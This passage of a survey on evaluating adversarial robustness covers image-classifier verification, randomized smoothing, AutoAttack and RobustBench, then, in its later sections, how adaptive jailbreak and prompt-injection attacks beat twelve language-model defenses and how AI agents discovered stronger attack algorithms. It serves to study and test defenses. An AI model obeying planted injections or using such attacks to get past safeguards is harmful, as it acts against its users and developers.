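| Smaller convolutional | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
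| Smaller convolutional | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| Smaller convolutional | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |
| Larger convolutional | 0.3 | 80.30% | 75.81–75.88% |

PGD's estimate of robust accuracy was almost exact at a perturbation budget of 0.1 but nearly 10 percentage points too high at 0.4. These networks have no known gradient masking, so an attack can produce a substantial error by failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

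At a budget of 0.3, the larger network's robust accuracy under PGD was 3.0 points higher than the smaller one's, but the true lead was about 1.6 points. PGD overstated the smaller network's robust accuracy by 3.1 points and the larger one's by at least 4.4. It still ranked the two networks correctly, but the same errors would have reversed the ranking if the smaller network had been one point ahead.

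Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was much more likely to miss an adversarial example when the image's minimum distortion was close to the budget. On such images, even a small overestimate of the distance makes the attack fail. If one network has many more such images than another, the attack will overstate the first network's robust accuracy by more, even if it overestimates distances equally on both.

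### Verification since 2017

The network in the ground-truth study had about 20,000 weights. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results on image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two datasets of small photographs. A further track included a 138-million-parameter ImageNet network, though some of its problems allowed changes to only one pixel. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their designers had removed layers to make verification feasible.

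The winner, α,β-CROWN, first computes linear upper and lower bounds on each unit's output, which a graphics card can do quickly. If these bounds are too loose to settle the problem, it splits units into active and inactive cases and computes tighter bounds for each. It solved 2,575 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. NeuralSAT came second with 2,437 and PyRAT third with 2,092. The problems also include networks for aircraft control and databases, so the totals don't measure performance on image classifiers alone.

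A claimed proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. The judges' counts of incorrect results, which include missing counterexamples, were zero for α,β-CROWN, two for CORA, five for NeuralSAT and 55 for SobolBox. SobolBox samples inputs and can wrongly report that none violates the property. One set of test problems, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that attacks struggle to find, so any claimed proof there is probably due to a bug. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that worked on one computer but not on another, because their hardware rounded numbers differently. They want future tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

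### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness within the budget. The true robust accuracy of a network must lie between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give both figures for the same CIFAR-10 networks, using AutoAttack as the attack and α,β-CROWN as the verifier. They first trained a teacher network with PGD, then trained a student with the same architecture to give the same output on an adversarial image as the teacher gives on the unaltered one. The student's training also minimized an upper bound on the loss, computed from the range of values each unit could take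 within the perturbation budget.

| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 2/255 | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| Student, 8/255 | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Teacher, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |

At a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack overstates the student's robust accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues call this kind of overstatement a network's obscurity to an attack. The upper bound here is proved, whereas comparing two attacks can only give a lower bound. But the student's training made it unusually easy to verify, so the result doesn't show that AutoAttack is equally accurate on other networks.

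AutoAttack may have missed adversarial examples, or the verifier may have failed to prove robustness that exists. Either could explain the teacher's gap of about 42 points, and the figures don't show which does. The "about 0%" means the verifier finished none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. PGD-trained networks have withstood many other attacks, so most of the gap probably comes from the verifier, but nobody has proved this for the teacher.

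Two networks can also rank differently under the two measures. Melis and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, CC-DIST, at 2/255, using the same teacher. CC-DIST had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (69.97% vs. 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% vs. 65.20%). The ranges between each network's two scores overlap, so either network could be more robust.

A ranking is certain when one network's certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. This happened on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, where the student's certified accuracy was 93.98% and the teacher scored 93.83% under AutoAttack. The student is therefore more robust on these test images, however many adversarial examples AutoAttack missed. Certified accuracy allows comparisons that don't assume an attack misses equally many adversarial examples on both networks, but the networks' ranges between certified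 accuracy and accuracy under attack have to be narrow or far apart.

### Randomized smoothing

Complete verifiers are too slow for most large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier around the network instead of analyzing its units. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and outputs the most common answer.

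Suppose the original network gives class A with probability p on noisy copies of an image, where p is above 1/2. An attacker who moves the image by an ℓ2 distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, which limits how much the answers can change. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and Φ(z) the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. After the move, the probability of class A is at least:

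Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This stays above 1/2, so A remains the most common answer, as long as:

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, the certified distance is about 0.5. The argument holds for any original network, whatever its size or gradients, so gradient masking can't inflate the certified distance.

Because nobody can compute p exactly, evaluators run the network on up to 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower confidence limit for p, as *RRISE* (2026) explains, so the certificate holds with high probability instead of certainty. Smoothing only requires estimating a probability, and standard statistics can limit the error in that estimate, whereas CLEVER's random samples can miss the steepest slope by any amount.

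Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5. According to *RRISE*, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces most of the sampling with an approximate calculation, and reports higher certified accuracy and nearly ten times faster certification. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and networks with a built-in limit on their slope as the best current approaches to ℓ2 certificates.

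A smoothing certificate applies to the new classifier, so it doesn't measure how robust the original network was. It can also be far below the new classifier's minimum distortion, because the formula uses only p and its result must hold even for the least robust network with that value. The number of samples also limits the certificate. With 100,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, it can't exceed about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same answer.

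### The price of a certificate

Fast verifiers can be much less accurate than a good attack. Tjeng and colleagues compared exact ℓ∞ distances on small MNIST networks with lower bounds from incomplete verifiers, which save time by allowing for outputs the network can't produce. The best lower bound was less than half the minimum distortion, so a network that was robust up to 0.1 would get a certificate below 0.05. The Carlini–Wagner attack's average error was much smaller, at 12%, though it was measured on different networks. A low certificate is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, just as a high distortion from an attack is weak evidence that it is robust.

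Developers can train a network to be easier to certify, but this usually makes it less accurate. In the CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255, the student's accuracy was almost 20 percentage points lower than its teacher's on unaltered images and 5.3 points lower under AutoAttack. Choosing the student means accepting this loss in exchange for a guarantee, even though the teacher may be more robust.

Because verification is hard to scale, Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a defense on a small network before using it on larger ones. They argue that if a defense fails on a large dataset, it will probably also fail on a small one, where a verifier can detect the failure. This is a sensible way to reject bad defenses, but a proof on ten MNIST images doesn't show how well the same training method protects a large ImageNet classifier, because the proof applies to only one set of weights.

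A certificate also applies only to its threat model. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.5/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, this is about 0.0013, or a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. Verifiers can handle other kinds of change, such as camera movement, but often only over tiny ranges. One set of problems in the 2025 competition covers images from a moving camera. Its example limits are 0.01 millimeters of forward movement and 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

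## Standard attack ensembles and the rankings built on them

Most large networks are too big to verify, so researchers try to make attack results comparable by running the same strong attacks on every network. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which became the standard set. It exposed large errors in published results and changed the ranking of many defenses. But a network can withstand these particular attacks without being robust.

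### AutoAttack's four parts

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the published advice on testing defenses could get misleading results. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, and noted that most papers relied on PGD or something weaker. AutoAttack combines four attacks that search in different ways:

- APGD with the usual cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
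- APGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, and also aims at nine classes in turn.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the class scores in the right direction, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

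APGD takes 100 steps and starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The attack therefore explores the allowed region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

Defensive distillation had already shown a weakness of cross-entropy, which is that very large class scores can make its gradient vanish without changing the network's answers. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing one difference between scores by another:

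DLR = −(z_y − highest other score) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 6 and 3, the loss is −(9 − 6)/(9 − 3) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, APGD reduced accuracy to 79.67% with cross-entropy and to 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss.

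AutoAttack has internal settings, such as the number of steps, but Croce and Hein fixed them for all datasets, networks and norms. An evaluator therefore can't weaken the attack by choosing a bad step size, which is an easy mistake to make with PGD.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, a rule that Athalye and colleagues had already recommended. The results for k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, show how much lower this measure can be than an average over the attacks. The network classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly. APGD lowered this to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with DLR, FAB did not lower it, and Square Attack lowered it to 20.44%. These four results average 43%, but the network classified only 18.50% of images correctly under all four attacks. The combined figure is lower than Square Attack's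 because the other attacks fooled the network on some images where Square Attack had failed.

### Published models re-tested

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, using the perturbation budgets the models were designed for. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and by more than 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from PGD with 180 restarts. They also ran nine tests on models with random components, averaging each gradient over 20 runs of the network. Robust accuracy was lower than published in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

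Robust accuracy dropped much more for some networks than for others, which changed the ranking. The table lists six of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These are the five with the highest published robust accuracy and the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

| Rank by published figure | Published | APGD, cross-entropy only | AutoAttack | Rank under AutoAttack |
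|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% | 17 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% | 22 |
| 3 | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.53% | 1 |
| 4 | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% | 16 |
| 5 | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% | 21 |
| 17 (PGD-trained) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% | 10 |

Four of the five apparent leaders were less robust than the PGD-trained network from 2017. Across all 25 networks, the rank correlation between the published figures and AutoAttack's is only about 0.38. The budget was the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that weak attacks can put models in the wrong order, as Weng and colleagues' argument implies.

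The third column shows that running the same attack on every network isn't enough to fix this. APGD with cross-entropy is a reasonable attack with no step size to choose, yet it ranks the network that comes first under AutoAttack fifth. The network it ranks first, at 89.48%, has a robust accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack.

### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It ranks classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with separate tables for ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks and common image corruptions such as noise. The perturbation limits are fixed, for example at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10. The organizers run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the designers' figures, and they offer many of the networks for download. An earlier site, RobustML, relied on volunteers to submit attacks on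 published defenses, but too few did.

RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs often make attacks fail without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them. They concede that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if a reliable test appears.

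The leaderboard also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure any attack has produced. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the organizers invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly to stop designers from tailoring their defenses to AutoAttack. In the 2021 version, the top three CIFAR-10 networks scored 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and the best known figures were lower by at most 0.06 percentage points. The small gap is reassuring, but the extra attack behind those figures also followed gradients, so it might have missed the same adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

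By 2022 the leaderboard covered more than 120 defenses, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which uses a program to choose how to combine AutoAttack's components. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still described RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness. The paper criticizes the leaderboard for listing only robust models, since readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy each one lost in becoming robust.

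### Thirteen defenses and the objection to any fixed attack

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, argue that no automatic tool can evaluate every defense, because for any given attack someone can build a fragile model that stops it. The designer only has to find out what the attack's search relies on and remove it. k-Winners-Take-All is close to a deliberate example, because its designers chose a discontinuous function to make gradients useless.

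Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the papers proposing these defenses had included an adaptive attack, compared with about a third of those in a similar 2018 study. The re-tests still defeated or substantially weakened all 13 defenses, and the designers of 12 confirmed the results. The table covers eight defenses for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The ℓ∞ budget was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble (0.01) and the original test of the mixed-precision ensemble (0.1).

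| Defense | Original accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% | below 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | below 5% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixed-precision ensemble | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
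| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

The last three kept some robustness, but the new techniques were not the reason. Mixup inference, which averages the network's outputs over blends of the input with other images, added almost nothing to the 42.5% the network scored without it. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. An adversarially trained network scored 32% with ME-Net, while the same architecture scored over 40% with adversarial training alone. Asymmetrical adversarial training also did worse than ordinary PGD training.

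The other five defenses need different measurements. One detector of adversarial images, which its designers said caught 71.4% of attacks, caught none of the new ones. A second detector also caught none, and the CIFAR-10 classifier behind it fell to 0% accuracy. An attack on a generative classifier evaded both the classifier and its detector on every CIFAR-10 image. A defense against attacks that change only a few pixels failed at a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended network. A defense for speech recognition raised the median distortion needed for a successful attack only from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

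Some of these attacks required close study of the defense. The first detector rejects an image if random noise changes its class scores too much. Ordinary attacks produce images that are unusually close to the boundary between classes or unusually far beyond it, and the detector can catch both. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an altered image whose class scores matched those of an unaltered image from another class. AutoAttack doesn't do this, and its standard form can't be applied to detectors.

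Other failures were much simpler. The original evaluation of the diverse ensemble used only 10 steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack fooled the network on the remaining images. AutoAttack is designed to prevent this kind of mistake by setting the step size automatically and using more than one method.

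Four of the 13 defenses also appear in the AutoAttack study. According to Tramèr and colleagues, AutoAttack only partly defeated two that they broke completely. Against k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 18.50% and their attack reduced it to 0.16%. Their attack averaged each gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smooths out the jumps. But against ME-Net with adversarial training, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 26.3% and their attack only to 32%. Although the two groups may have tested different copies of the network, the result suggests that an attack that experts design for one defense can still be weaker than a standard one.

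### The case for a fixed test

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defense, not as the strongest possible attack. This use is compatible with the objection to fixed attacks, which applies only to defenses that pass, because a defense that fails is fragile no matter how the attack works.

Adaptive attacks also take expert time to design, and their strength depends on who designs them. If one team attacks defense A and another attacks defense B, a reader can't tell whether a difference in the results comes from the defenses or the teams. The 13 original papers overstated robustness even though most of them used adaptive attacks. A fixed attack at least gives every defense the same test at publication, and others can then try to lower the measured robustness.

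AutoAttack estimates robustness more accurately for some kinds of network than for others. For one MNIST network trained to be verifiable, it gave a robust accuracy of 93.96%, and the proved lower bound was 93.32%, so its error was at most 0.64 points. But it greatly overstated the robustness of the defense that combined noisy, resized copies of an image. The credibility of RobustBench's rankings therefore depends on its exclusions, which limit the leaderboard to networks on which gradient attacks usually work.

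### The attack frontier

AutoAttack's results don't show how much further a better attack might lower the measured robustness. Scionis and colleagues propose a way to measure this, building on AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues' benchmark of attacks. For each minimum-norm attack a, they plot a robustness curve ρ_a(ε), the share of images for which the attack finds no adversarial example within distance ε.

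Next, they run a whole pool of attacks and keep the shortest distance for each image. The curve for these distances is the attack frontier, the lowest curve that the pool can produce. A weaker attack finds longer distances, so its curve lies higher and has a larger area under it. If ε_min is the distance at which the frontier reaches zero, the area for attack a is:

A(a) = ∫ ρ_a(ε) dε, from 0 to ε_min

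The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) compares the area that the attack removes with the area that the frontier removes:

AOI(a) = [ ρ(0) · ε_min − A(a) ] / [ ρ(0) · ε_min − A(frontier) ]

Here ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, so ρ(0) · ε_min is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Suppose a network classifies three images correctly, and the shortest distances in the pool are 1, 2 and 6. The frontier reaches zero at 6, and the area under it is the average distance, 3. An attack that finds distances of 1, 3 and 6 has an area of 3.33, so its index is (6 − 3.33)/(6 − 3) = 0.89.

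An index of 1 means that the attack matches the best results in the pool, which may still be far from the minimum distortion. Suppose a set of attacks finds distances of 1, 2 and 6 for three inputs, which gives it an index of 1. Then someone adds a new attack to the pool that finds 0.5, 1 and 3. The frontier now reaches zero at 3, with an area of 1.5. The older set has an area of 2 up to that point, so its index drops to (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.5) = 0.67, although its own results haven't changed. Only a complete verifier can show that no shorter distance exists. The pool of Scionis and colleagues contains only gradient attacks, as they acknowledge. If a network masks its gradients, all of these attacks may overestimate the distances, and the best of them will still score close to 1.

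Scionis and colleagues used the index to build new sets of attacks. A program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever attack, or extra running time for an attack, raises the average index most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The program chose the sets using 17 defenses, and the researchers then tested them on 13 others. In ℓ2, the set limited to 4,000 queries per image matched or exceeded AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13. AutoAttack used up to about 7,000 queries on the same networks at the standard budget. With 12,000 queries, the new sets matched or exceeded AutoAttack on all 13 defenses in ℓ1 and on 10 in ℓ∞.

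This comparison slightly favors the new sets, because the frontier comes from the same pool as they do and AutoAttack isn't in it. Comparing robust accuracy at the standard budgets avoids this bias. In ℓ2, the new sets still did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 defenses, and with 12,000 queries they lowered one ImageNet network's accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. In ℓ∞, the most commonly tested norm, AutoAttack was ahead on eight of the 13, though only by 0.2 points on average.

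To save time, Scionis and colleagues also suggest rejecting a new defense if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an older defense's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new defense's curve. This rule correctly predicts which defense would do better after 12,000 queries each. It doesn't prove that the new defense is less robust, because the older defense's curve is also only an upper bound, though they draw that conclusion in one example.

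### Changing the budget and changing the attack

Scionis and colleagues ranked the same defenses with AutoAttack at ten perturbation budgets (ε) and describe the rankings as highly unstable. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet defenses moved by at least two. Because the attack was the same at every ε, these changes come from the choice of budget, not the strength of the attack. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one defense leads another by 71.1% to 58.9%, but their order reverses at a larger budget.

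The ranking scores each defense by the area under its whole curve, as a share of the area obtained by taking the most robust defense for each image. The score doesn't depend on a single perturbation budget ε, but it still depends on the attacks and on which defenses are compared.

They also report each defense's accuracy at the standard ε under both AutoAttack and their own strongest set of attacks, which isolates the effect of attack strength. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ2, the two rankings are almost identical. One defense rises from sixth to fourth place, two others swap places, and no defense moves by more than two places. The defenses that change order are within about one percentage point of each other under both attacks, or about 10 of the 1,000 test images. For these networks, replacing one strong attack with another affects the rankings far less than changing ε does.

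The ranking is much less stable when the first attack is weak. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks at an ℓ2 perturbation limit of ε = 0.25, first with 10 steps of PGD and then with 200. (The "budget" in their title is the amount of computation, not ε.) After 10 steps, ViT-B/16 still correctly classified 60.1% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack, but after 200 steps it correctly classified only 8.4% of them. DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points between the two attacks, while 17 of the 42 networks lost at least 20.

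The share of images that survived 10 steps had a rank correlation of −0.006 with the size of the later drop, so a high score after 10 steps did not predict whether it would last. The rankings at 10 and 200 steps could still be related, because this correlation compares the first score with the drop, not with the final score. Nearly all 42 networks had no adversarial training. When Huang and colleagues tested four robust networks in the same way, none of their scores fell between 10 and 200 steps at this small ε, mainly because the correct class started with a much larger lead over the others.

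Running 200 steps on every network took 41 GPU-hours instead of about two, so Huang and colleagues looked for a way to tell which networks need the longer test. They measured how much further 10 steps of PGD reduced the correct class's lead than a single step did, relative to the drop that a linear approximation predicts. A large value suggests that the loss function is curved and that the attack is still making progress. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later drop in score. If an evaluator could run the longer test on only 11 networks, choosing those with the highest values would catch 11 of the 17 whose scores fell by at least 20 points. Choosing the 11 with the best scores after 10 steps would catch five.

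## Twelve language-model defenses re-tested with adaptive attacks

AutoAttack works as a standard test for image classifiers because it has a loss to follow and a fixed perturbation budget to search within. Attacks on large language models, which generate text, usually have neither. Researchers study two main threats to these models. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a cyberattack. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against that user's wishes.

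*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defenses.

### Why there is no norm ball to search

The limit on how much an image attack can change the image keeps the correct answer the same. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that jailbreaks have no comparable limit, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input. The attacker's text doesn't have to resemble any original text.

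Minimum distortion therefore has no counterpart here, and evaluators report the ASR over a list of attack goals. The true ASR is the share of goals that at least one allowed input achieves. A measured ASR counts only the goals for which the attack found such an input, so it can't exceed the true ASR if the evaluator judges each success correctly. As with images, a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

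Strong attacks are also harder to build for language models than for image classifiers. Text consists of separate words and symbols, so an attack can't shift it slightly along a gradient as it can a pixel value. There is also no formula that defines "harmful". An image attack with no limit on distortion should succeed on every image, so evaluators can easily check whether it works. But according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), automated attacks on language models typically fall well short of 100% success even when the model has no defense.

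### From near zero to above 90%

The 12 defenses are of four kinds:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to filter out suspicious text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

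According to Nasr and colleagues, evaluators usually test such defenses by reusing a fixed set of prompts that worked on earlier models, or by running a search algorithm with little computing power and without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues re-tested the defenses with gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and human attackers. For each defense, they chose the methods they expected to work best, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

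Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, models that can use tools such as email and calendars. The agent carries out a user's task while some of the data it reads contains an injection. With AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching was as low as 1%. The adaptive search raised it above 95% for both.

The defenses trained on known attacks did no better. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%, and the attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues compare this with adversarial training for image models, which failed when it used weak attacks.

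PIGuard resisted best among the filters, but attacks on it still succeeded 71% of the time. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked, so secrecy stopped some attacks but not most of them.

### How much of the low score came from the defense

The table gives results for two of the underlying models, with AgentDojo's fixed attack and the adaptive search.

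| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so every defense tested on that model would get a perfect score. Spotlighting's 1% has a similar explanation, because Spotlighting was run on top of MetaSecAlign, which had already reduced the fixed attack's success rate to 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. The rise from 1% to above 95% did occur, but Spotlighting contributed little to the low starting point.

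PIGuard and MELON better illustrate how testing with a fixed attack can mislead. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, each defense reduced the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero, so an evaluator could have concluded that both stop every attack. Under the adaptive search, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate by 29 percentage points and MELON by 11. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

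The adaptive figures are still lower bounds on the true ASR. The search stopped after 800 queries per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues believe more attempts would also produce a high ASR on GPT-5 Mini.

### What people found that the search missed

In image research, simple algorithms find adversarial examples far more reliably than people do. Nasr and colleagues found that people were still better than algorithms at attacking language models in 2025. They held an online contest with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo, and the participants beat every challenge.

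The contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each pairing a defense with a model. In every scenario, at least one person broke the defense, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. An evaluator who relied on the search alone would have wrongly counted about nine of the 29 as resistant.

The comparison favors people because it sets the pooled results of everyone who tried a scenario, often a large group, against a single run of the search. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. People's advantage therefore probably came more from the number and variety of attackers than from a typical person being better than the search.

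### The case for the strongest attacker

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense has to withstand the strongest possible attacker, who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. This is the usual assumption in computer security. They consider a defense insecure if someone can beat it by running a cluster of GPUs for a day. They want evaluators to try as hard as they can to break a defense and, if they can't, to conclude only that they failed "to prove that the defense is broken".

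The researchers also warn against using their figures to rank the defenses, because they kept each defense's original benchmark where possible and chose different attacks for different defenses. For example, the 100% for Circuit Breakers measures harmful answers to a list of requests, while the 71% for PIGuard measures unwanted actions by an agent. Even with the same benchmark and search, results varied widely between runs, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

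The argument is a convincing reason to reject claims of near-perfect security, but it is less helpful for choosing between imperfect defenses. If attackers can send any text and have ample resources, their success rate is near 100% against almost every defense in the study, so it barely distinguishes one defense from another. Image researchers avoid this problem by limiting perturbations to a fixed size, ε.

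A defense that stops low-effort attacks may still be useful. On one contest task, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON, although MELON counts as broken when judged by the strongest attacker. These percentages are rough, however. On another task, PromptGuard appeared to raise the success rate for five of the six models, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much, so part of the change is probably due to differences in who took part and which attacks they submitted.

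Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can usefully block unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 12-defense study, discuss the broader view that making failure less likely may be enough. They agree that layered defenses have protected users, but object that outsiders can't rigorously test complicated and secret systems. Whether less frequent failure is enough depends on the harm, since a company can tolerate an occasional rude answer more easily than an occasional payment to a thief.

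### When to stop attacking

An evaluator can stop after breaking a defense, but one who fails has to decide whether the defense is strong or the attack needs more work. The strongest-attacker standard includes no rule for deciding this. The spread in results among contest participants suggests that the outcome also depends on who is attacking.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when they tested the defense Progent in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent checks each action the agent proposes against a set of rules and blocks those the rules don't permit, rather than trying to recognize malicious text. On a small open model, it reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack written by hand had a success rate of only 2.6%.

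Since the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed ones, it may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues say their result is consistent with rules of this kind being harder to defeat than filters, but doesn't establish that they are. They used one attack template on one model and did not test stronger automated attacks.

### Attack algorithms found by AI agents

A robustness figure can also go out of date while the model stays the same. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents discovered attack algorithms stronger than the 30 or more existing ones they started with. Against the larger version of MetaSecAlign, the best new algorithm reached an ASR of 100%, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method in the same test. Anyone relying on the earlier figure would have overestimated the model's robustness by 18 percentage points.

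Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing methods, so much stronger attacks than the known ones can exist without any new ideas. *Claudini* proposes such automated searches as the minimum standard for testing a defense. Evaluations would then depend less on the skill of individual researchers, but the results would still depend on which AI agent ran the search and what it had to build on. The agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks.

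### Benchmarks that adapt to the defense

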